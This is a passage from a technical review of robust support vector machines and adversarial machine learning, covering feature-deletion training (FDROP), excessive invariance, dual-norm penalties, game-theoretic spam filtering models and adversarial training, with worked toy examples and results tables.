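| 4 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Up to K = 2, FDROP raises the weights so that the remaining words still produce a margin of 1. At K = 3, doing this would increase the weight penalty by more than it reduces the loss, so some loss remains. At K = 5, the worst version of the email is empty and no weights can reduce the loss, so the best weights are zero. Globerson and Roweis say they limit K because, if every feature can disappear, the classifier has no access to the data in the worst case.

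The filter trained with K = 3 also makes the mistake described above. It gives an email containing only "meeting" and "regards" a score of 0.8 and classifies it as spam, even though the three words that made the original email spam are gone. Adding this short email to the training set as legitimate mail does not fix the problem. Deleting three words from the spam email then produces a copy of the legitimate one, so the two losses again add up to at least 2 and the best weights are all zero. In a real collection, longer emails would prevent the weights from all being zero.

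A single K for all emails therefore works poorly for short ones. In the ECML spam test, where tuning selected K = 14, any training email with 14 or fewer different words had a worst-case loss of at least 1 whatever the weights. Training on such an email cannot increase the weights of the words that already point to its class. A designer could instead set K to a fixed share of each email's words. Training would be no harder, because FDROP already finds the worst deletion separately for each email.

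Globerson and Roweis found that FDROP loses its advantage over an ordinary SVM when too little evidence remains. They used 5,000 emails from one author's mailbox, 40% of them spam, with 185 words as features, and trained on only 50 emails. FDROP made fewer errors than the SVM until about 20 features were missing from the test emails. Beyond that, both had an error rate of about 40%, no better than calling every email legitimate.

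Training a classifier to withstand feature deletion can help even when no features are deleted. On a second dataset, the public SpamBase collection, FDROP beat the SVM under those conditions. Globerson and Roweis suggest that the mail was changing or that the SVM had overfitted its small training sample.

A classifier can be made too invariant, however, and not only when nothing is deleted. According to the chapter in *Dataset Shift*, edited by Quiñonero Candela and colleagues, a large enough training set may also make the extra protection unnecessary. As described earlier, the chapter uses validation to choose K, with K = 0 as an option.

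Validation can detect a K that lowers accuracy on the validation data, such as one that makes a filter miss more untouched malware. But it can't detect errors on inputs that the data do not contain. The filter that classifies "meeting" and "regards" as spam loses no validation accuracy if no validation email looks like that. Research on neural networks has shown that such hidden errors can be common in classifiers with excellent test accuracy.

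### Ignoring what makes a digit a digit

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built an image classifier that can run backwards. It converts an image into one score per class plus leftover numbers that play no part in the classification. They combined the class scores from one image with the leftover numbers from another, then ran the network backwards to produce a new image. It looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same scores as the first. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they could combine almost any image content with any set of scores. A similar attack worked on a conventional network, so the reversible design was not the cause.

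They also planted an easy clue in the MNIST training digits. In one version a single extra pixel revealed the class by its position, and in the other each class had its own type of background texture. The networks made almost no errors on the training images. For the test, Jacobsen and colleagues removed the pixel or assigned the textures at random:

| Planted clue | Test error, conventional network | Test error, reversible network | Test error, reversible network with new loss |
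|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 73.80% | 57.09% | 34.73% |
| Background texture | 87.83% | 73.71% | 59.99% |

"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" attributes the problem to the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which gives a network no reason to learn the shape of a digit when a single pixel is enough to identify it. The paper's new loss adds a second classifier that tries to predict the class from the network's outputs other than the class scores, and penalises the network when that classifier succeeds. This pushes information about the class into the scores.

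The hinge loss has the same gap, because it is zero once the margin reaches 1. An SVM's penalty on squared weights encourages it to use the digit's other pixels as well, so it would probably depend less completely on the planted one. FDROP should do better still, because with K = 1 its opponent can delete the planted pixel from every training image, which forces the classifier to learn from the digit. A small K therefore reduces this kind of over-invariance, although a large K creates another kind. The texture would be harder to remove because it covers the whole background, so deleting a few pixels would not erase it.

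### A correct guarantee for the wrong answer

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported that networks trained to withstand small changes were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended networks. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) explained why and measured the effect with human judges.

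Tramèr and colleagues consider defences that make a classifier ignore every change up to a fixed distance. Each image has a smallest change that would turn it into another class. If the fixed distance is shorter than that change, larger but harmless changes may still fool the classifier, and if it is longer, the classifier learns to ignore a change that matters. A single distance can avoid both errors only if every harmless change is smaller than every harmful one. They prove that constructing a distance measure with this property is as hard as classifying the images perfectly, since one could then label any image by its nearest labelled neighbour.

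To find harmful changes within the permitted distance, the researchers took an MNIST test digit, searched for the closest training image of a different class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and altered the digit to resemble it. One version of the attack altered only a small number of pixels, while another could alter every pixel by up to 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

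The few-pixel attack succeeded on 55 of 100 digits, with an average of 26 of the 784 pixels altered. With a limit of 0.4, the automated attack succeeded on 37% and the hand-made changes on 88%. On the successful few-pixel examples, an undefended network agreed with the people 80% of the time, while five robust networks agreed 27% to 58% of the time. All six had classified 99% of the unaltered digits correctly. Each percentage for altered digits is based on a few dozen images, but networks trained to withstand larger changes agreed with the people less often.

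A mathematical proof guaranteed that one network would classify at least 87% of the test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The proof was correct, but it assumed that the original label still applied after the change. On the 100 automatically altered digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with the people 12% of the time.

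The certificates for a linear SVM depend on the same assumption. If a spam email is certified against three deletions, the filter will still call it spam after any three deletions, including those that leave only "meeting" and "regards". That mistake doesn't help a spammer, but the reverse one could. If the designer's model lets the opponent insert four words into legitimate mail as well as spam, any certified legitimate email is still classified as legitimate after four insertions. A spammer can then add a four-word advertisement to such an email and be sure it will be delivered. The designer can avoid this by allowing insertions only in spam, but a defence that uses a fixed distance around every example can't make that distinction.

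The size of K matters for digits too. Tramèr and colleagues changed a digit's class by altering about 26 pixels on average, close to the K of 25 that worked best for FDROP on the digits 4 and 7. Their attack could add ink as well as remove it, while FDROP's opponent can only remove it, so 25 deletions will change the class less often than 25 changes of either kind. At K = 50, however, the modelled deletions made a 5 look like a 3, and training still required the classifier to label it a 5.

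High test accuracy did not reveal the problem because MNIST digits are centred and upright, so some crude measurements predict the class well. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of bright pixels, which is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and remains one after changes of 0.4 per pixel, but has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. When they added small rotations and shifts during training, the networks' labels matched people's more often. Networks trained to withstand large changes still matched people's labels less often than an undefended network did.

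### Two harmless changes can conflict

Even if every allowed change preserves the class, withstanding one kind can make it harder to withstand another. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, in *Can we have it all?*, studied random rotations together with targeted changes to each pixel of at most 8/255 of its range. The table gives the accuracy of one type of network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes:

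| Training images | Untouched | Rotated by up to 180° | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.9% | 34.0% | 0.1% |
| Rotated | 85.0% | 83.8% | 0.0% |
| Attacked | 80.1% | 33.1% | 44.9% |
| Rotated and attacked | 54.6% | 53.7% | 32.8% |
| Rotated and attacked, gradually harder | 65.0% | 61.4% | 36.0% |

Adding rotations to training on attacked images lowered accuracy under attack by 12 points and accuracy on untouched images by 25. Adding attacks to training on rotated images lowered accuracy on rotated images by 30 points, but accuracy on untouched images fell just as much, so the network became less accurate overall. When training included no rotations, adding attacks lowered accuracy on rotated images by less than a point, from an already low 34%. Making both the rotations and the attacks harder in stages recovered part of the accuracy lost by combining them. In separate plots by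 Kamath and colleagues, networks trained on larger attacks changed their predictions more often when images were rotated.

They also prove that the two goals conflict on an artificial task in which one feature matches the class with probability p and many weak features change places when the input rotates. If p is 0.8, a classifier that classifies 97% of rotated inputs correctly can classify at most 76% of attacked ones correctly. This limit applies to every classifier, including a linear SVM, but only on that task.

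*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) describes how such a conflict can arise. A shift of up to three pixels in each direction can move an informative feature to any of 49 positions. A classifier can withstand the shift by ignoring all 49, but it then relies on weaker features that a little noise can overwhelm. Linear classifiers are even more constrained. One that gives the same score to every possible shift of an image, with pixels wrapping around at the edges, must weight all pixels equally. Like the classifiers in the earlier two-pixel example, it measures only total brightness, a cue much like the count of bright pixels in MNIST. The digit experiment used shifts of only one or two pixels, so the Invar-SVM's weights could still differ.

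Introducing harder transformations in stages would not help an Invar-SVM. Its objective is convex and, with the squared-weight penalty, has a single best set of weights, so the order of the transformations in training doesn't affect the final classifier. The designer can ease the conflict only by changing the transformations, the features or the weight penalty.

### Recent work

Newer studies have looked for changes of any size that a network ignores. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, heavily altered CIFAR-10 images so that a network still classified all of them correctly with almost complete confidence. A second network, trained separately, recognised only 48.5% of them. Training against small attacks did not reduce the effect. Borji's direct evidence that people also struggle to recognise the images comes from a pilot with five participants. Unlike the images of Tramèr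 and colleagues, most of these become unrecognisable rather than turning into a different class.

However it is trained, a linear SVM has the weakness that some changes to an email don't affect its score. Adding two "viagra"s to the original toy email raises its score by 3.0, and adding five "meeting"s lowers it by 3.0, so the email with both additions gets the same score as the original. With a vocabulary of 206,908 words, there are 206,907 independent directions in which an email can change without affecting the score. Invariance training determines which directions these are but cannot reduce their number.

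Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (*Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, 2025) found that training against attacks can also make a network's invariances more like those of humans. They searched for images that differed as much as possible from a reference image but had a similar effect on the network's unit for that image's class, then asked 25 people to identify them. When the search maximised differences in pixels, people recognised the images from an attack-trained network more easily than those from an ordinary one. This advantage shrank when the search maximised differences in the network's deeper layers. A linear SVM has no deeper layers, so only the pixel comparison has an equivalent there.

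Other recent work makes the assumption about labels explicit. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) defines an adversarial change as one that preserves the true label, so turning a 6 into a 9 does not count. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes training on models of natural variation, such as different amounts of snow in a photograph, rather than on every change within a fixed distance. Teo and colleagues' transformation sets already allow this, but the designer still has to decide the maximum amount of snow to include.

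For FDROP, people can help decide whether K is too large before training ends. The sorting step produces the worst version of every training email, and a designer can show a sample of these versions to readers who do not know the original labels. If the readers no longer recognise the spam, K is too large for those emails.

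## How does it compare with other ways of making a support vector machine robust?

An ordinary SVM has some protection against tampering because its penalty on large weights limits how much a small change to an input can change the score. Other penalties on the weights do the same, and each corresponds to a particular kind of opponent. The Invar-SVM can therefore be compared with methods that don't explicitly model an opponent.

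### Penalties that stand in for an opponent

Suppose the opponent can add any change δ to an example, provided its size ‖δ‖ is at most r. The margin becomes y w·x + y w·δ. The first term doesn't depend on δ, so the opponent makes the second as negative as possible. Its lowest value is −r‖w‖\*, where the dual norm ‖w‖\* is the largest value that w·δ can take for a change of size 1. The worst-case hinge loss is therefore

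max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of max(0, 1 − y w·(x + δ)) = max(0, 1 − y w·x + r‖w‖\*)

Training against this opponent means requiring a margin of 1 + r‖w‖\* instead of 1. The dual norm depends on how the designer measures the size of a change. The table gives the damage from a change of size 1 to the two earlier three-word filters, which both give a score of 3 to an email containing all three words:

| How the designer measures a change | Dual norm | Damage, weights 3, 0, 0 | Damage, weights 1, 1, 1 |
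|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any one feature | Sum of absolute weights | 3 | 3 |
| Euclidean distance | Length of the weight vector | 3 | 1.73 |
| Sum of the changes to all features | Largest absolute weight | 3 | 1 |

In the first row, the opponent can move every feature by 1 and moves each one against its weight. In the last row, the opponent can move the features by a total of 1 and uses all of it on the feature with the largest weight.

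The last row best matches an attacker who edits a few words, because K edits to binary features add up to a total change of K. A penalty on the largest weight (a maximum-norm penalty) directly limits the damage, so the classifier can reach a high score only by spreading its weight over many features. The first row's penalty, on the sum of absolute weights, gives no reason to spread the weight and tends to set many weights to zero, which Dekel and colleagues argue makes a classifier more vulnerable to deleted features. A defence against slight changes to every pixel can therefore make a classifier more vulnerable to an attacker who erases a few pixels.

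FDROP's loss has the same form, but with the sum of the example's K largest margin contributions in place of r‖w‖\*. That sum differs from one email to the next. Suppose the toy filter also has a weight of −2 for "invoice", a word the spam email doesn't contain. FDROP's opponent can't use this weight, so with K = 1 it still deletes "viagra", which lowers the score from 3.5 to 0.5. An opponent who can change the counts by a total of 1 inserts one "invoice", which lowers the score to 1.5.

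The dual norm thus covers inserted words, which FDROP does not. But it also requires every email to have a margin large enough to withstand impossible changes, such as removing "viagra" from an email that doesn't contain it.

### The opponent hidden in an ordinary SVM

In the formula above, the opponent has a separate budget for each example, and the dual norm is inside the hinge loss. An example with a large enough margin adds nothing to the total. In an ordinary SVM, the penalty is outside the loss and always counts. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, identified the opponent that corresponds to this arrangement. It has a single budget c to divide among all the training examples. They prove that if no linear classifier separates the two classes, the worst-case total loss for a budget measured in Euclidean distance is

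c‖w‖ + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ w·xᵢ)

For example, suppose the toy filter gives three emails margins of 3.5, 0.4 and −0.2. Their losses are 0, 0.6 and 1.2, or 1.8 in total. The weight vector has a length of 1.76, so an opponent with a budget of 1 can lower one margin by 1.76. Lowering the first email's margin doesn't change the loss, because the margin stays above 1. Lowering the third's raises the total loss by 1.76, to 3.56. No other choice does more damage, because each unit of lost margin adds at most 1 to the loss. When the classes can't be separated, every classifier has an example like the third, on which the opponent can use the whole budget to raise the loss.

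An ordinary SVM penalises half the squared length of the weight vector instead of the length, but Xu and colleagues explain that the two versions are equivalent once the designer adjusts the constant. The ordinary SVM is therefore already a worst-case classifier, but against a weak opponent, whose changes to all the examples can total at most c. An opponent who could change each of m examples by c could make changes totalling mc.

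Xu and colleagues consider separate budgets overly conservative, and point to earlier findings that an ordinary SVM often does better when the disturbance is neutral noise. This is a good argument for noisy measurements but a poor one for spam, because editing one message doesn't limit how much a spammer can edit the next. The equivalence also requires the classes to overlap. The ECML test has far more words than training emails, so a linear classifier can almost certainly separate the training data, and the formula then gives only an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

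The same view explains why scaling features before training often improves accuracy. According to Xu and colleagues, giving all features roughly the same variance amounts to assuming that the disturbance lies in an ellipsoid in the original units, which allows larger disturbances in features that vary more. They suggest splitting the training data in half, treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other, and using the differences to choose the norm and the size of the penalty. But this would measure natural variation, and a spammer's edits may look quite different.

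Their result also holds with kernels, which cause trouble for FDROP. The opponent then moves examples in the kernel's feature space. Under a mild condition on the kernel, a small change to the input causes only a small change in that space, so the protection carries over to the original inputs. But it protects only against small movements, in any direction, and deleting an important word may be a large movement.

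### Capping the weights

Dekel and colleagues' method combines simulated deletions with a maximum-norm penalty, in the form of a cap C on every weight. The designer gives each feature a value, and the opponent can delete any set of features whose values add up to at most N.

The margin they require grows with V, the total value of the remaining features. Let P be the total value of all features minus N. The loss is zero only if the margin is at least V/P. With ten features worth 1 each and N = 4, the classifier needs a margin of 1 after the worst deletion but 1.67 on the intact example. FDROP needs a margin of 1 in both cases.

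Because the cap replaces the squared penalty, training is a linear program. It solves the deletion problem exactly if every feature value is 0 or 1. Otherwise it is an approximation, and the gap in the average loss is at most C when the inputs are suitably scaled. The program needed a server with 16 GB of memory for the MNIST digits, so Dekel and colleagues also adapted the perceptron. For each example, their version deletes the most damaging features, updates the weights of the remaining features if there is any loss, and cuts back any weight that exceeds the cap. The final classifier averages the weights from all steps. In their experiments, the linear program seemed more accurate when features disappeared, and the perceptron did better when noise replaced them.

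One synthetic test shows how well the method can work with good prior knowledge. Dekel and colleagues created 1,000 examples with 20 features, flipped 20% of the labels, and then added two features that copied the label. When one copy was deleted from the test data, neither an ordinary SVM nor their method made any errors. When both were deleted, the SVM's error rose to 47.7%, almost as bad as guessing, while their method's rose to 22%, close to the 20% that the flipped labels make unavoidable. But they had given each copy a value of 10 and set N to 20, which prepared the classifier for exactly this deletion.

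Dekel and colleagues also prove a bound on the error rate under attack for new examples from the same source, which Globerson and Roweis did not attempt for FDROP. The bound loosens as the number of features grows relative to the number of examples, so it would probably be useless for a filter like the one in the ECML test.

A second theorem covers the case where random noise replaces features. If features range from −1 to 1 and the noise averages zero, replacing 50 features pushes the score the wrong way by more than 21.5 times the cap in at most 1% of cases. An opponent who chose the 50 values could push it by 50 times the cap. Because random errors partly cancel out, a classifier with many redundant features can tolerate far more random replacements than ones chosen by an opponent.

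### Moving spam towards legitimate mail

Zhou and colleagues let the opponent change every feature at once, but only in malicious examples. Their free-range opponent can move each feature a fraction C_f of the way to the lowest or highest value it normally takes. If C_f is 1, a malicious example can take any values within those ranges.

Their restrained opponent moves each malicious example towards a target t, such as the average legitimate email. Feature j can move by at most

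C_ξ × (1 − C_δ |tⱼ − xⱼ| / (|xⱼ| + |tⱼ|)) × |tⱼ − xⱼ|

The constants C_ξ and C_δ lie between 0 and 1. A larger C_ξ allows more movement and a larger C_δ allows less. The fraction in the middle makes large relative changes harder, on the assumption that larger changes remove more of the message's value to the spammer.

Suppose "viagra" occurs twice in a spam email and never in legitimate mail. With C_ξ = 1 and C_δ = 0.5, the opponent can lower the word's count from 2 to 1. Unlike FSCALE's opponent, it can also insert a word that the spam lacks, raising that word's count from 0 to half its average in legitimate mail. With C_δ = 1, the opponent can't change either count.

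Both versions lead to convex quadratic programs, by the same use of duality as in FDROP. Zhou and colleagues tested them on the SpamBase emails and on a collection of web pages. The attack moved each malicious example 50% or 70% of the way towards a random legitimate one. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Training | Emails, no attack | Emails, 50% | Emails, 70% | Web pages, no attack | Web pages, 50% | Web pages, 70% |
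|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 88.1 | 74.2 | 68.0 | 87.4 | 64.4 | 53.4 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.1 | 88.2 | 81.7 | 75.7 | 81.4 | 72.7 | 59.1 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.9 | 82.4 | 81.5 | 80.2 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| Restrained, middle setting | 87.4 | 84.9 | 80.4 | 85.5 | 77.2 | 64.1 |

The middle setting is C_δ = 0.5 for the emails and C_ξ = 0.5 for the web pages, with the other constant at 1. The ordinary SVM's accuracy varied by up to about two points between repeated runs, so small differences mean little.

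On the web pages, the free-range classifier with C_f = 0.9 had the same accuracy whatever the attack, as it would if it gave every page the same label. This is the clearest example of a worst-case method failing because the designer assumed too strong an opponent. The restrained version did much better, but Zhou and colleagues overstate its advantage when they write that it loses no accuracy without an attack. On untouched web pages, it lost one to two points at the middle setting and about five at C_ξ = 0.9.

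### Averaging over random changes

Training on random deletions minimizes the average loss rather than the worst-case loss. Suppose "viagra" supplies all of an email's margin of 3, so deleting it raises the hinge loss from 0 to 1. If each word has a 10% chance of being deleted, the average loss is only 0.1, but if a spammer can delete any one word, the worst-case loss is 1. Training on random deletions therefore penalizes reliance on a single word much less.

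It does favour more even weights, however. Van der Maaten and colleagues call their approach marginalised corrupted features, because they average over all possible corruptions mathematically and never create the corrupted copies. It works out most simply with a squared loss, (w·x − y)². Suppose training deletes each feature with probability q and divides the surviving values by 1 − q, so that each feature keeps the same average. The expected loss is then

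(w·x − y)² + q/(1 − q) × Σⱼ (wⱼ xⱼ)²

The extra term is the sum of the squared margin contributions, multiplied by a constant. Like FDROP's penalty, it depends on the example and is largest when a few features dominate. In the toy email, the squares add up to 10.61, of which "viagra" accounts for 9.0. But FDROP subtracts the K largest contributions in full, while the random deletion term includes all of them.

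The average hinge loss has no such simple formula, so Chen and colleagues minimise an upper bound on it by solving a series of least-squares problems, reweighting the examples after each one. They also trained SVMs on corrupted copies of Amazon book reviews. The error fell as they increased the number of copies per review from 1 to 256, and their averaging method, which is equivalent to using infinitely many copies, had the lowest error.

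Both groups compared their methods with FDROP on the full set of MNIST digits, deleting pixels from the test images at random. Van der Maaten and colleagues' version with a logistic loss made fewer errors than FDROP at every level of deletion. With half the pixels missing, its error was 60% lower than that of ordinary logistic regression. FDROP improved only modestly on an ordinary SVM. Chen and colleagues' SVM beat FDROP and the ordinary SVM once more than 10% of the pixels were missing.

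Van der Maaten and colleagues conclude that preparing for the average case is better than preparing for the worst case when features go missing at test time. Their evidence supports this only for random deletion. They tuned each classifier on images with the same share of missing pixels as the test images. Neither study included an attacker who chose which pixels to delete.

Random deletion can also improve accuracy on untouched data. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, it reduced the error of Chen and colleagues' SVM from 32.2% to 29.4%. A designer worried mainly about faulty sensors or small training sets therefore has good reason to prefer it to FDROP.

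### Giving the attacker separate aims

The Invar-SVM models a zero-sum game, in which the opponent gains exactly what the classifier loses. Real spammers want their messages delivered and read, and don't care about making a filter's loss as large as possible. Brückner and Scheffer therefore give the sender a separate objective to minimize. It combines a loss that rises with the filter's score for each email and a penalty for altering emails, proportional to the squared distance between the original and altered versions.

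In their Stackelberg model, the designer chooses the weights that will give the filter the lowest loss after the sender has seen them and made the best response. If the sender's loss is the negative of the filter's, the sender chooses the version of each email that maximises the filter's loss minus a penalty for altering the email. If the designer replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the alterations and uses the hinge loss, the model becomes an Invar-SVM.

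Other choices for the sender's loss give different classifiers. If the loss rises in proportion to the score, the sender moves every email by the same step against the filter's weights. With a step of 0.1 times the toy filter's weight vector, each score falls by 0.31. Training therefore requires a margin of 1.31 for spam but only 0.69 for legitimate mail.

Legitimate senders also want their mail delivered, so in this model their changes help the filter. The opponents in FDROP and FSCALE instead make legitimate training emails look more like spam. Brückner and Scheffer also tried a logistic loss for the sender, which levels off once an email is safely past the filter. With the lowest penalty on changes they tested, the modelled sender added 14.6 words to the average spam email and deleted 17.6, but added only 1.4 to the average legitimate email and deleted 1.6.

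This realism makes training harder. A Stackelberg model is a bilevel program, like Li and Vorobeychik's, and even the simplest bilevel programs are NP-hard. Brückner and Scheffer found a version that standard software can handle, but it is generally not convex, so the software may stop at a solution that is only locally best. It also assumes that the sender can reach any point in the feature space, which isn't true when each feature records only whether a word is present.

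In Brückner and Scheffer's earlier model, both sides choose at the same time. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither side can benefit by changing alone. They prove that exactly one equilibrium exists if the two losses are smooth and convex and move in opposite directions as the score rises, and if the penalties and the sets of available choices meet some further conditions. The hinge loss has a kink, so it isn't smooth, and they used a logistic loss instead.

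### Is the zero-sum model too pessimistic?

Brückner and Scheffer object that preparing for the worst case is overly pessimistic against a sender who is only trying to reduce the sender's own costs. A small invented game illustrates the objection. The designer can build a filter that relies on a few strong words or one that spreads its weight, and the spammer can add innocent words or delete incriminating ones. The numbers are the cost to the designer:

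| Filter | Spammer adds words | Spammer deletes words |
|---|---|---|
| A few strong words | 1 | 10 |
| Even weights | 4 | 5 |

The zero-sum designer chooses even weights because the loss then can't exceed 5. Suppose deleting words ruins the sales pitch, so the spammer always does better by adding words. The Nash solution is then the filter with a few strong words, with a loss of 1, while the zero-sum designer has accepted a loss of 4 to guard against deletions that no sensible spammer would make.

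But if the spammer deletes words anyway, the Nash designer's loss is 10. The spammer might do this out of spite, or the designer might have misjudged how much the deleted words were worth. Brückner and Scheffer acknowledge this weakness. They add that a game can have several equilibria, and both sides may do very badly if each prepares for a different one. The Nash solution also loses its guarantee if the sender can test messages against the filter before choosing what to send, as Lowd and Meek's spammers did.

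The Stackelberg model handles this last problem because it assumes the sender has seen the filter, but it still requires the designer to know the sender's costs. The zero-sum model requires only a list of possible changes, and its guarantee holds whatever the sender wants, as long as the sender makes only the listed changes.

The game models mostly beat the Invar-SVM in the tests on later mail, but those tests don't establish whether giving the sender and the filter separate aims made the difference. In 2009, Brückner and Scheffer also tested a model in which the sender's loss was the exact opposite of the filter's, except for a penalty on each alteration. It did slightly better than the Nash model on the public emails and about equally well on the private ones. They credit the advantage of both models over the Invar-SVM to this penalty, which the Invar-SVM replaces with a fixed limit on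 alterations. In that test, at least, penalising alterations seems to have helped more than modelling what the sender wanted. Under Rota Bulò and colleagues' attacks, where the attacker knew the exact weights, the Invar-SVM was more robust than the Nash SVM on most tasks.

### Adversarial training of neural networks

Adversarial training, a standard defence for neural networks, uses the same pair of nested problems as the Invar-SVM. For each batch of training examples, it searches for small changes that raise the network's loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed examples.

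Both methods keep the worst change fixed while they update the weights, even though a different change may be worst afterwards. Danskin's theorem justifies this. Brückner and Scheffer use it in their 2009 model to show that the slope of the worst-case loss equals the slope of the loss at the worst change. The training step that deletes "viagra" from the toy email and then updates the other weights relies on the same principle.

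For a linear classifier, the search can be solved exactly. If the opponent can change each pixel by up to ε, the worst change moves every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight, and the margin falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This is the first row of the dual-norm table. A common attack on neural networks uses the same formula, with the slope of the loss at the current image in place of the weights. This is only an approximation, because the slope changes as the image changes, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recalculate the slope each time.

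Even these can miss the worst change, so a network that resists the attack used in training may fail against a better one. FDROP avoids this problem because its sorting finds the worst change. Its training problem is also convex. Because a network's is not, two training runs on the same data can produce networks with different weaknesses.

An Invar-SVM with a kernel falls between the two. Its training problem is still convex in the classifier, but as with a network, the search for the opponent's worst change can have many local solutions unless the opponent has only a short list of changes to choose from.
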